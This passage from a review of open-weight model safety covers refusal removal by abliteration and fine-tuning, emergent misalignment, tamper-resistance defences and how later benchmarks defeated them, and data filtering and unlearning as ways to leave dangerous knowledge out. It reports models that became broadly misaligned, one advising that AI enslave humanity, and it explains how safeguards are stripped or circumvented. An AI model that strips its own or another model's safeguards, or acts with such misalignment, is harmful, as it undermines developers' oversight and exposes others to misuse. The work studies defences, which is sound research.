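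An altered model can still act as an assistant but make different decisions from the original. Fafuła tested this on a task that gave the models no reason to refuse. Each model played the research director of an investment fund, read a fixed set of analysts' notes about a company on the Warsaw Stock Exchange and predicted whether its shares would rise or fall over the next week. Two original models and their abliterated versions each made five predictions per company per week, covering 60 companies over 18 weeks, for a total of 21,600 decisions. The original models refused none of their 10,800.

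Weekly share prices are close to unpredictable, and none of the models showed any skill at predicting them. A consistent difference between two versions that read the same notes must therefore come from inclination rather than better forecasting. Each model also had to give its confidence and write a sentence criticizing its own decision.

| Change after abliteration | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|
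| Share of predictions that the price would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Words expressing uncertainty, per 100 words of self-criticism | −0.95 | −2.17 |

Both altered models were more optimistic than the originals. The rising market does not explain the difference, because the originals were tested on the same market. In weeks when the market fell, the difference was still 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen. Damage to the models' general competence is also an unlikely cause, because every model produced valid output throughout and Qwen followed the detailed instructions as well after the edit as before.

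The optimism result is the strongest because Fafuła registered that prediction before collecting the data. A second registered prediction, that very low confidence would become rarer, failed because almost no model expressed very low confidence to begin with. Fafuła drew up the list of uncertainty words after the run, so the result based on it is exploratory.

Fafuła rejects the idea that the altered models just speak more freely, partly because their stated confidence moved in opposite directions. This contrast is weaker than it sounds, since Gemma's average fell by less than 0.01. The share of Gemma's decisions with a stated confidence of 0.60 or lower did rise from 16% to 30%, but its choices were as consistent across the five repetitions as before.

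An imprecise refusal direction could explain why side effects differ between models. Averaging harmful and harmless requests also captures whatever else distinguishes the two sets, which may include some general caution. Wollschläger and colleagues found that directions trained to leave harmless replies unchanged lowered TruthfulQA scores less, which is consistent with this explanation. But Fafuła did not test an edit of similar size in a random direction, so the optimism could come from changing the weights at all rather than from removing refusal.

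The study is also limited to a narrow task in one language and one role, and its altered models all came from one outside developer whose exact procedure is not public. Fafuła also discarded a complete run after finding that the altered Gemma model came with an outdated formatting file that garbled its instructions. An earlier pilot had pointed to a different conclusion because the two model versions it compared had been compressed with different software. Anyone who compares a downloaded altered model with its original can easily mistake a packaging fault for a change of character.

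### Whether training away refusal makes a model malicious

Fine-tuning could affect character more than ablation does, because training can change any of the weights that help produce the wanted replies. In the clearest example, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*) trained a model to write insecure code and found that it began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. They call this emergent misalignment.

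According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the paper (2026), GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time after training and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with none before. Some answers recommended that artificial intelligence enslave humanity, and others gave violent advice. The effect also appeared in the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. How it spreads from one task to others remains unclear, according to Nature Asia's English summary.

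This shows that narrow training can change a model's behaviour broadly, but not that training away refusal makes a model malicious. In the harmful version of the experiment, the examples showed an assistant putting users at risk by giving them insecure code they had not asked for. One of the journal's referees notes in the *Peer Review File* that the effect does not appear when the user deliberately asks for insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment*, the team's earlier paper, reports that the effect also disappears when the user wants the code for a computer security class. The code was insecure in these versions too, so what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions must matter.

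Training that removes refusal usually pairs open requests with answers that fulfill them. In that respect, it resembles the versions that produced no broad misalignment. A model trained this way would probably help with anything rather than turn against its user. The comparison is indirect, though, because help with a fraud or an assault harms other people even when it serves the person asking, whereas a request for code in a security class has an innocent purpose.

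The earlier paper also describes models that became misaligned only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt and otherwise seemed normal. Someone who tests an altered model only through ordinary conversation could therefore miss a serious change in its character.

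## Training refusal to survive tampering

Developers cannot stop people from changing a published model, but they can try to train it so that its refusals survive the change. Researchers call this tamper resistance and have proposed dozens of ways to achieve it. Most of these defences protect against either fine-tuning or ablation, but not both.

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) point out that a developer could get strong tamper resistance by overwriting a model's weights with noise, which would also make the model worthless. Evaluating a defence therefore requires measuring both how often the model still refuses after an attack and how much the defence reduced the model's abilities beforehand.

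### Rehearsing the attack during training

Tamirisa and colleagues' own method is called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. Ordinary safety training adjusts the weights so that the model refuses now. TAR adjusts them so that the model would still refuse after someone had fine-tuned it on harmful data. At each step, the training software simulates a short attack on the current weights, measures how strongly the attacked model prefers harmful answers to refusals, and changes the original weights to reduce that preference. Training tries to make this sum as small as possible:

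loss = λ₁ · L_refusal(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. The first term is small if the attacked model is still more likely to refuse than comply. The second is small if the model still predicts ordinary text well and its activations on that text have barely changed. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two terms.

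The team applied TAR to Llama 3 8B, ran five fine-tuning attacks on the result and compared it with other versions of the same model.

| | Conversation score before the attacks (MT-Bench, out of 10) | Average attack success afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 8.1 | 72.5 |
| Circuit breakers | 8.0 | 84.8 |
| TAR | 6.3 | 63.9 |

TAR lowered the average attack success rate by about 9 points, but it also lowered the model's conversational quality by 1.8 points. The method worked much better for suppressing knowledge about weapons than for protecting refusal. Its resistance also varied when the attacks differed from those simulated in training.

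A related method tries to make harmful fine-tuning backfire. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) describe it in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* under the name SEAM. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones. Each gradient points in the direction in which its loss rises fastest. A small training step of size η on harmful data moves the weights by −ηg_h, which changes the loss on ordinary answers by roughly

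−η (g_h · g_b)

SEAM trains the model until the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions. The product g_h · g_b is then negative, so the change is positive, and each training step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at other tasks. An attacker would get a model that complies but is no longer useful. However, this only protects the model if the attacker trains it.

### Disrupting the states behind harmful answers

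With circuit breakers, another method from 2024, the developer trains the model to make its activations on harmful material perpendicular to the original ones, while keeping its activations on ordinary text the same. If the model needs the original activations to write a harmful answer, it should then fail to write one even when a jailbreak gets past its refusal.

The defence barely lowers MT-Bench scores, and Tamirisa and colleagues found that it resisted jailbreak prompts. After fine-tuning, though, the protected model answered more harmful requests than one with ordinary refusal training. Truong (2026) tested circuit breakers against ablation in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* and found that they didn't help there either. After ablation, Llama 3 8B scored 5.69 without circuit breakers and 5.54 with them on Truong's refusal score, where higher numbers mean more refusal. For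 Gemma 2 9B, the two scores were almost identical.

### Making refusal outlast ablation

Ordinary refusals are short and nearly all alike, which may be one reason a single direction can control them. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) describes training models on longer refusals, with the aim of spreading the refusal signal over many tokens. Each refusal gives a neutral overview of the topic, declines, and then briefly explains the ethical reason.

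| | Refusal rate before → after ablation (%) | MMLU before → after ablation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100 → 92.7 | 46.4 → 41.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 100 → 90.9 | 65.0 → 64.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 100 → 96.7 | 59.6 → 54.4 |

According to Young, the refusal rates of ordinary versions of such models fall by 70 to 80 points under the same treatment. Two of the three protected models also lost about 5 points on MMLU when ablated, so the attacker got a weaker model that still refused. However, these models are small, and the result covers one kind of ablation.

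A more direct approach is to ablate the refusal direction during safety training, so that the model has to learn to refuse without it. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) introduced this method, ReFAT. The direction moves as the weights change, so ReFAT recalculates it every few training steps. Young reports that ReFAT cut the success rate of ablation on Llama 3 8B from 53% to 10%. A later method, which removes the direction at random during fine-tuning, reportedly cut attack success by about 95%.

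Kuo and colleagues built a similar step, ART, that developers can add to defences such as TAR and SEAM. It lowered the success rate of the attacks they tried by 10% to 20%, but *Fool's Gold* (2026) notes that between 49% and 68% of attacks still succeeded in ART's own evaluation.

### Hiding the direction

Ablation finds the refusal direction by comparing average activations, so a developer might instead try to make that comparison fail. Truong's method replaces the refusal signal with small random vectors, called aliases, in the parts of the network that write it. It then corrects the parts that read the signal so that they respond to an alias as they would have to the original. The model should behave as before, but comparing the averages no longer reveals a clear direction.

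| | Refusal score after ablation | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, unprotected | 5.7 | 69.1 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3 8B with aliases | 7.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, unprotected | −16.0 | 74.1 | 56.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B with aliases | −1.3 | 69.3 | 33.6 |

The defence gives Llama a modest gain and does it little harm. The unprotected Llama kept more than half of its original score of 10.0, which suggests that the ablation was weak to begin with. Gemma gains a lot of protection but lost two-fifths of its mathematical ability. Truong also warns that the defence is useless if the unprotected original is already public, because an attacker can edit that version instead. A developer would therefore have to apply it before the first release.

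*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) adds a false signal instead of disguising the true one. It rewrites a few little-used neurons so that they respond to the refusal signal with a large output perpendicular to it. If harmful and harmless requests differ by 3 units along the refusal direction and by 12 units along this decoy direction, the averaged difference is (3, 12). Its cosine similarity with the true refusal direction is 3/√(3² + 12²), or about 0.24, so an attacker who erases the averaged difference is mostly targeting the decoy.

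The edit takes about two minutes on one GPU. In Llama 3 8B, it lowered the success rate of standard ablation from 85% to 1.8%, and in six model families the rate stayed below 10%. Against an attacker who adapted to the defence, the worst-case success rate was 65%. The best of the trained defences, which need more compute, did only slightly better, at 58%. Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker does no fine-tuning and has no copy of the original model.

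The newest method of this kind tries to remove the difference that ablation relies on. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, measure how well the refusal direction separates harmful from harmless requests with

d = (m₁ − m₂)² / (v₁ + v₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the average positions of the two groups along the direction and v₁ and v₂ are their variances. If the averages are 6 apart and each variance is 1, d is 18 and the groups hardly overlap. If training brings the averages to within 1 of each other, d falls to 0.5 and they overlap heavily. INSEP lowers d while training the model to give the same refusals and helpful answers as before. To satisfy both demands, the model has to base its refusals on something other than the averaged direction.

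On Qwen 2.5 7B, INSEP reduced the harm score after standard ablation from 0.80 to 0.05 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and left the MMLU score unchanged at 0.78. But the prompts used in the attacks largely overlapped with INSEP's training data. The team did not test fine-tuning attacks, or attacks that use training to find a new direction.

*Fool's Gold* instead assumes that attackers will succeed in removing refusal. Its defence makes most of the model's answers to hazardous requests false once refusal is gone.

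### Teaching refusal during pretraining

All of these defences modify a model that has already learned to refuse. Safety pretraining starts earlier, in the hope that refusal will depend on many features learned alongside the model's other abilities. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on several experimental versions of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model. The versions combine up to four measures: filtering out unsafe text, rewriting unsafe passages as educational or cautionary ones, tagging harmful material, and including dialogues that contain refusals.

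The researchers ablated each version and gave it 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests. The version with all four measures still refused most of the harmful requests, and its refusal rate fell the least. The version with only filtering and rewriting had refused the most before ablation but answered many of those requests afterwards. A high refusal rate at release was therefore a poor predictor of how much refusal would survive ablation.

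Agnihotri and colleagues used 50 harmful requests per model, so each reply changes the refusal rate by two percentage points. They measured only refusals, so any loss of ability is unknown. Their ablation may also have been weak, because it removed no refusals from Qwen3-14B, whereas the attacks Brugere and colleagues used seem to have worked on that model. The result is encouraging, but it needs repeating on larger models with stronger attacks.

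### What later tests found

Defences have often performed much better in the papers that introduced them than in later tests. In their review, Casper and colleagues found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined several such claims in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and warned against relying too heavily on these methods. Young cites their work as evidence that small changes to an attack can overturn a claim of durability.

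Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TAMPERBENCH*, a common test for comparing such claims. They ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, five of which were versions of Llama 3 8B with published defences, including TAR, ReFAT and circuit breakers. For each model and attack, they tried many settings and kept the most harmful resulting model that had lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The limit matters because a badly damaged model can agree to everything and still be useless to an attacker. Without the limit, the most compliant version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59% before the attack.

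All 21 models, defended or not, scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT under at least one attack. The unprotected Llama 3 8B reached 0.88. TAR lowered this worst-case score by 0.12, but before any attack the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the unprotected model. Part of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. In preliminary tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to alter as their 8-billion-parameter counterparts.

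The team themselves also applied seven defences to three models. Four left average harm under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on both chat models. Two others ruined the Llama models, whose MMLU-Pro scores fell below 0.10, and still left most of the harm possible.

Some defences did help against a much weaker attack, in which only a small part of the training data was harmful. After careful tuning, a defence called Booster reduced the harm score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, no version of the tuned defences brought the score below 0.82. Such defences may therefore do more to help someone who customises a model in good faith and wants to keep its refusals than to stop someone determined to remove them.

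Kuo and colleagues asked whether defences against fine-tuning also stop simpler attacks that involve no training. The table shows success rates on Llama 3.1 8B before and after abliteration.

| Attack success (%) | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 13 → 85 | 5 → 97 | 7 → 97 |
| SEAM | 2 → 73 | 0 → 96 | 1 → 93 |
| TAR | 5 → 26 | 4 → 62 | 29 → 33 |

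SEAM offered almost no protection on two of the three test sets. TAR did better, but its figures are uncertain because two tables in the same paper give different success rates for abliteration against it on HarmBench, 33% and 77%. Across all the model sizes and families tested, abliteration succeeded against the defended models between 16% and 96% of the time.

The scoring favours the attacker because it counts a request as answered if any of 96 edited versions of the model answered it. When the team picked one edit in advance, SEAM's rates were 58%, 84% and 8%. Even so, a defence against fine-tuning does not necessarily protect against other attacks. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* makes the same criticism of the field, arguing that people who run a model themselves can often change its behaviour without training.

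Defences designed for ablation have fared unevenly too. Brugere and colleagues retrained six published defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and ran five attacks on each. They combined safety and usefulness in one score:

score = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU / original MMLU)

Coherence is the share of replies that are well-formed text, directness is the share that answer the question, and over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model declines. Taking the lowest of the three scores prevents a defence from offsetting incoherent replies with a better score on another measure.

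| | Average harm, Qwen 2.5 7B | Harm under the worst attack, Qwen 2.5 7B | Score, Qwen 2.5 7B | Mean score, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| ReFAT | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| ART | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Refusal aliases | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| INSEP | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Qwen was least harmful when defended with refusal aliases, but only 53% of that model's replies answered the question, so much of its apparent safety came from damage to the model. ReFAT made Qwen more harmful than it was with no defence, although the method had worked well on Llama 3 8B in 2024. Each of the six published defences scored below the unprotected version on at least one of the eight models.

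INSEP's first place is less certain than it looks in the table, because its inventors ran the comparison. They used the rival methods' published settings, and tuning those settings raised some of the rivals' scores by up to 0.32. One of the five attacks was also of a kind that INSEP, unlike its rivals, trains against. On Qwen, though, the best rival still scored only 0.76 after tuning, compared with INSEP's 0.86. An independent test that includes fine-tuning would show how much of this lead is real.

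### Whether newer models resist better

Young compared five pairs of older and newer releases and found no general rise in resistance, either to edits that remove a direction or to the one edit that does not look for a direction. The table shows the results for each pair and how refusal changed from the older to the newer model before any edit.

| Newer minus older model (percentage points of refusal) | Originals | After direction-based edits | After the other edit |
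|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 32B and 27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma, 27B and 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo, both 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small, 22B and 24B | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen, 7B and 4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

The first column shows that the newer model in both Qwen pairs already refused more before editing. Direction-based edits left a gap of about the same size, so the newer models may have started with more refusal without being any harder to edit. Mistral's newer model also initially refused far more than its predecessor, but the edits left both at about the same level.

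The newer OLMo was more resistant to direction-based edits but not to the other method. That resistance may not come from safety training, because differences in a network's design can also weaken an edit. The method also made a large difference for Gemma 4 31B, which refused 40% to 90% of harmful requests after the direction-based edits and 0.6% after the other one.

Young gave each method a fixed amount of searching, so the refusal rates that remained are not necessarily the lowest an attacker could reach. Other people had already published edited versions of some of the same models. One version of the newer OLMo refused 0.7% of the harmful requests, compared with 10.8% after Young's most successful edit. For the larger of the two newer Qwen models, the figures were 1.4% and 14.0%. Both published versions stayed within a point of the original models in average ability.

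### One release against unlimited attempts

The difference between Young's edits and the published ones reflects a general advantage for attackers. A developer has to choose a defence before release and anticipate every kind of change that people might make, while an attacker needs only one change that works. The attacker can look for it on a private copy, where the developer can't see failed attempts, close an account or fix the weakness.

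Kuo and colleagues' results for SEAM show how much repeated attempts help an attacker. A randomly chosen edit got answers to 4% of the AdvBench requests, but 96% of the requests got an answer from at least one of the 96 edits. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, the expected figure would be 1 − 0.96⁹⁶, or 98%. A defence that stops 24 attempts out of 25 therefore gives little protection against someone who can make a hundred attempts and check the results automatically.

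The defence in a downloaded model is also fixed at release, while the methods for removing it keep improving. Young notes that defences designed to hide or protect a direction may lose their value as people move to edits that don't use one. Attackers can also combine methods, and most of the defences against ablation have not been tested against fine-tuning.

A defence can still be worthwhile if it makes tampering hard enough to deter most people. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that tampering will not stay that hard. Getting around a safeguard is largely an engineering task, and an attacker can delegate much of it to a capable AI model. A defence that takes expertise to defeat at release may therefore become easier to defeat each year, even if nobody discovers a new kind of attack.

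## Leaving the dangerous capability out

Developers have not yet found a way to make refusal survive people who can edit the weights as often as they like. Capability absence is an alternative, in which the model never learns the dangerous material in the first place. The argument for it has four steps:

1. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusal cheaply.
2. Nobody can recall weights after publication, and users can switch off any safeguard that runs outside the model.
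3. A developer therefore cannot rely on an open-weight model's unwillingness to stop a determined user.
4. Against such a user, the only protection left in the model is what it cannot do.

The first step is well supported for models with up to about 70 billion parameters, where removing refusal costs a few dollars. It needs qualifying for the largest models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced people, but that one altered copy can spread to many users. The second step is hard to dispute.

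The fourth step concerns only protection inside the model. A person planning an attack may also need materials, equipment and practical skill, and Tse and colleagues' framework counts society's resilience as a separate factor in the risk. The argument also doesn't show that a developer can keep the dangerous knowledge out without ruining the model, or that the knowledge would be hard to put back.

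### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether filtering can meet these conditions. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some with text on a dangerous subject and some without it. As a stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons, they used the subjects in the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that Epifantsev and colleagues also used.

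The filter had two stages. In the first, a simple program searched every training document for key terms that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. The program kept any document that contained fewer than two of the terms, which was about 92% of the total. In the second stage, a small classifier selected which of the remaining documents to remove. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

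The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search had flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A weaker version used the classifier in the final stage and removed 5.0% of the documents there. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models' gaps in knowledge were not simply the result of less training.

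Measuring the missing knowledge was difficult because many WMDP questions are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and the unfiltered model reached only about 50%. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version of the test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no loss in everyday reasoning, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

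The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning each model on up to 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered subject, in 10,000 steps. At the end, the filtered models still showed substantial resistance to relearning it. By the team's estimate, filtering withstood more than ten times as much training as existing defences applied after pretraining, including circuit breakers.

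A few weight updates can remove refusal, but a model whose training data was filtered to leave out a dangerous subject still has to learn that subject. This need to learn missing material may also explain why harmful training generalized less well in the image generator that Russinovich and colleagues altered.

However, the filtered models were weak by current standards, and the team had not trained them to hold conversations. The tests measured factual knowledge, not the ability to plan or carry out anything. Other attacks might recover more of the filtered knowledge. An attack that manipulated the models' activations was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice questions, though not when the model rated each answer separately. The team suspects this attack taught the models to guess better.

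O'Brien and colleagues also added false documents about the subject to the training data, hoping that misinformation would be even harder to correct than missing knowledge. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone. It often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because text that merely sounded like biology helped them guess.

### Why unlearning is weaker

Filtering requires a developer to pretrain the model again, which is very expensive. Unlearning is cheaper because it starts from a finished model and tries to remove what the model already knows. A common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains the model to make this sum small:

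loss = ‖φ(dangerous text) − c·u‖² + α‖φ(other text) − φ₀(other text)‖²

Here φ is the model's activation at a chosen layer, φ₀ is the activation before unlearning, u is a fixed random direction and c sets how far to push along it. The first term pushes activations on dangerous text towards a meaningless point. The second term keeps activations on other text where they were, and α sets the balance between them.

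Further training can undo most of RMU's effect. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied RMU to the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B, and the model's score on WMDP's biology questions fell from 83.2% to 44.1%. Fine-tuning the model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with the life-science material removed, then raised the score to 78.3%. That training can hardly have taught the model so much biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

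*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a way to tell whether knowledge is hidden in a model or absent from it. An unlearned model and one retrained without the material are both trained on the same harmless data, then compared. The unlearned model tends to recover the material, while the retrained one ideally does not. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests that related text may act more strongly on the part of the model that holds the hidden knowledge, though this explanation covers only knowledge gained through fine-tuning.

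O'Brien and colleagues found the same contrast when they fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. Circuit breakers quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject did not change.

### Finer filters and larger models

Removing whole documents discards harmless text when only a few sentences are dangerous, and it misses dangerous sentences in documents that otherwise look harmless. Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, while preserving related knowledge of biology. Their classifier had to use context, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computing.

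In the most effective version, the training software replaced medical tokens with a blank marker and did not train the model to predict them. The team trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. To predict medical text as well as the largest filtered model, an unfiltered model would need about 1/7,000 as much computation. With whole-document filtering, it would need about 1/30 as much. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

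The token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Their scores fell slightly in biology but not in other subjects. These results are encouraging, but it is unclear whether they would hold for flagship models. A classifier always misses some dangerous text, and it misses more in a larger training set. K2-Horizon's largest model was trained on about thirty times as many tokens as were used in the main training stage of *Deep Ignorance*. If the share of dangerous text and the classifier's error rate stayed the same, about thirty times as much dangerous text would remain in the training set. Larger models may also learn more from each example.

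There is little public evidence on filtering at that scale. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI tested one form of filtering for gpt-oss and found it ineffective. They also found that the documentation for six of the ten most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025 mentions choosing training data for safety, but mostly in a few sentences or a paragraph. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal data, and leaves filtering for individual harms to future work.

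### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Another approach trains the model on the dangerous text but stores what it learns in weights that the developer can delete. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved a small share of a model's weights for this purpose. Training on text labelled dangerous changes only the reserved weights. When the model trains on text labelled safe, the software switches those weights off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

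This method is less affected by labelling mistakes than filtering is. If a filter misses a dangerous document, the whole network learns from it. With this method, the reserved weights already specialise in the subject, so they tend to absorb much of what the model learns from unlabelled text. Shilov and colleagues used it to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. It removed more of that knowledge than filtering did for the same level of other knowledge, but it slowed general learning by about 6%.

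In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave each sensitive subject its own removable module. They trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters on general text plus virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Removing a module worked about as well as filtering its subject from the training data, and the gap between models with and without the removed knowledge widened as the models grew.

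In another test, using 800-million-parameter models, half of the training data had no labels. After filtering, the model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model given 85% of the full training computation. With removable modules, the figure was 60%, so this method removed more of the knowledge but still left much of it in place.

Both methods have to start at pretraining, whereas Jin and colleagues' method works on finished models. It applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The team added eight experts to every layer, trained the router to send dangerous material to them, and then deleted them. They used a light version of RMU to clean up what remained.

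| Score on WMDP biology questions (%) | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| After ordinary RMU | 44.1 | 37.4 | 29.2 |
| Ordinary RMU, then unrelated fine-tuning | 78.3 | 82.0 | 60.8 |
| After deleting the new experts and cleaning up | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| Fine-tuned with the new experts attached, which were then deleted | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
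| Fine-tuned after the deletion | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |

Guessing scores 25%. Jin and colleagues emphasise the fifth row, in which the developer fine-tunes the complete model and deletes the experts just before release. But people who download the public version would have to fine-tune it without those experts, as in the last row. There, training on unrelated data restored a large part of the biology score in all three models. The result was still better than with ordinary RMU, but much of the knowledge had evidently stayed in the rest of the network. The main experiments also did not include an attacker who deliberately trains the model on the missing subject.

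### Looking up or working out what is missing

A model can also use knowledge it never learned in training if that knowledge is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well. Many assistants can search the web, so they may be able to find the missing facts that way.

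O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, the user could find it without the model. This is true of single facts, but a model can also save the user much of the work of reading and combining public sources.

The test also gives little evidence of how far searching can replace expertise. The team deliberately wrote questions that a non-expert could answer easily from the abstract, so a good score mainly requires reading comprehension. A real project would require knowing what to search for and noticing when a source is wrong. Human experts search their own fields better than non-experts do, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

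A strong model might also infer what the filter removed. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, picked up some basic French from scraps of it in English documents. More worryingly, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that the activations of Evo 2, a biology model, show signs of knowledge about how dangerous viruses are, even though the model's training data had been filtered.

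Filtering out a broader subject leaves a model less material from which to infer what was removed. According to Casper and colleagues, the evidence so far suggests that removing an entire field of science or engineering gives lasting protection, while removing a narrow topic does not. They list as open questions when models can learn dangerous capabilities from harmless text and how this changes with scale. Filters that work on today's models may therefore fail on models that reason better.

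### Skills that harmful and harmless work share

Some dangerous abilities may be impossible to separate from useful ones. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it, and a model that writes good code has learned a lot about how code fails. Casper and colleagues call it an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without also weakening defence.

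The experiments with removable parts offer some hope but don't settle whether a model can lose dangerous cybersecurity skills and still program well. Jin and colleagues lowered Qwen3.5's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 28.2%, while its MMLU score fell only from 82.4% to 80.7%. But their general tests did not include programming. Roland and colleagues kept ordinary code in the main part of their models and put cybersecurity papers in a module. They measured how well each model predicted text, which doesn't show whether a model without the module would be worse at breaking into a computer.

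Persuasion looks even harder to remove. A model can learn it from advertisements, speeches, novels and everyday arguments, and a model trained without any of these would write poorly. Much fraud and harassment also requires only fluent writing and some knowledge of people.

O'Brien and colleagues draw a related distinction between knowledge and propensities, or tendencies to behave in certain ways. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so a filter can remove most of their sources. A model can produce toxic text or try to comply with a harmful request without those facts. Earlier attempts to filter out toxic text sometimes made models less robust after safety training, possibly because a model needs some exposure to harmful behaviour to recognise it.

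Leaving dangerous capabilities out of a model can prevent only some kinds of misuse. Standard refusal tests include requests for hate speech, scams and harassment as well as dangerous technical knowledge. Filtering the training data may help with the technical requests, but a model that can write well can already fulfil most of the others.

### Costs to legitimate users

Filtering also takes knowledge away from people with good reasons to want it, such as students, doctors and vaccine researchers. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. O'Brien and colleagues think better classifiers can solve this problem.

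Even with a perfect classifier, developers would have to decide how much of a dual-use subject to remove. When Jin and colleagues removed hazardous biology, related subjects accounted for most of the resulting loss on MMLU. The ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the test but accounted for between 57% and 75% of the decline. Intern-S2 scored 68.2% on these subjects after the deletion and clean-up, compared with 85.8% after the clean-up alone. On all other subjects, the two versions differed by one point.

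Developers could publish the reduced model and keep the complete one for approved users. Removable modules make this practical because one training run produces both versions. But someone has to decide who qualifies. This approach also gives up some of the value of open weights, which Tse and colleagues say let defenders inspect and run a capable model on their own computers.

### Training the knowledge back in

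Filtering slows relearning but cannot prevent it. The table compares how much text on the removed subject researchers had to train an altered model on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. Each figure is a multiple of the amount needed after RMU.

| Text needed, relative to RMU | Medicine, 1.8 billion parameters (Rathi and Radford) | Biology, 254 million parameters (Shilov and colleagues) |
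|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1 | 1 |
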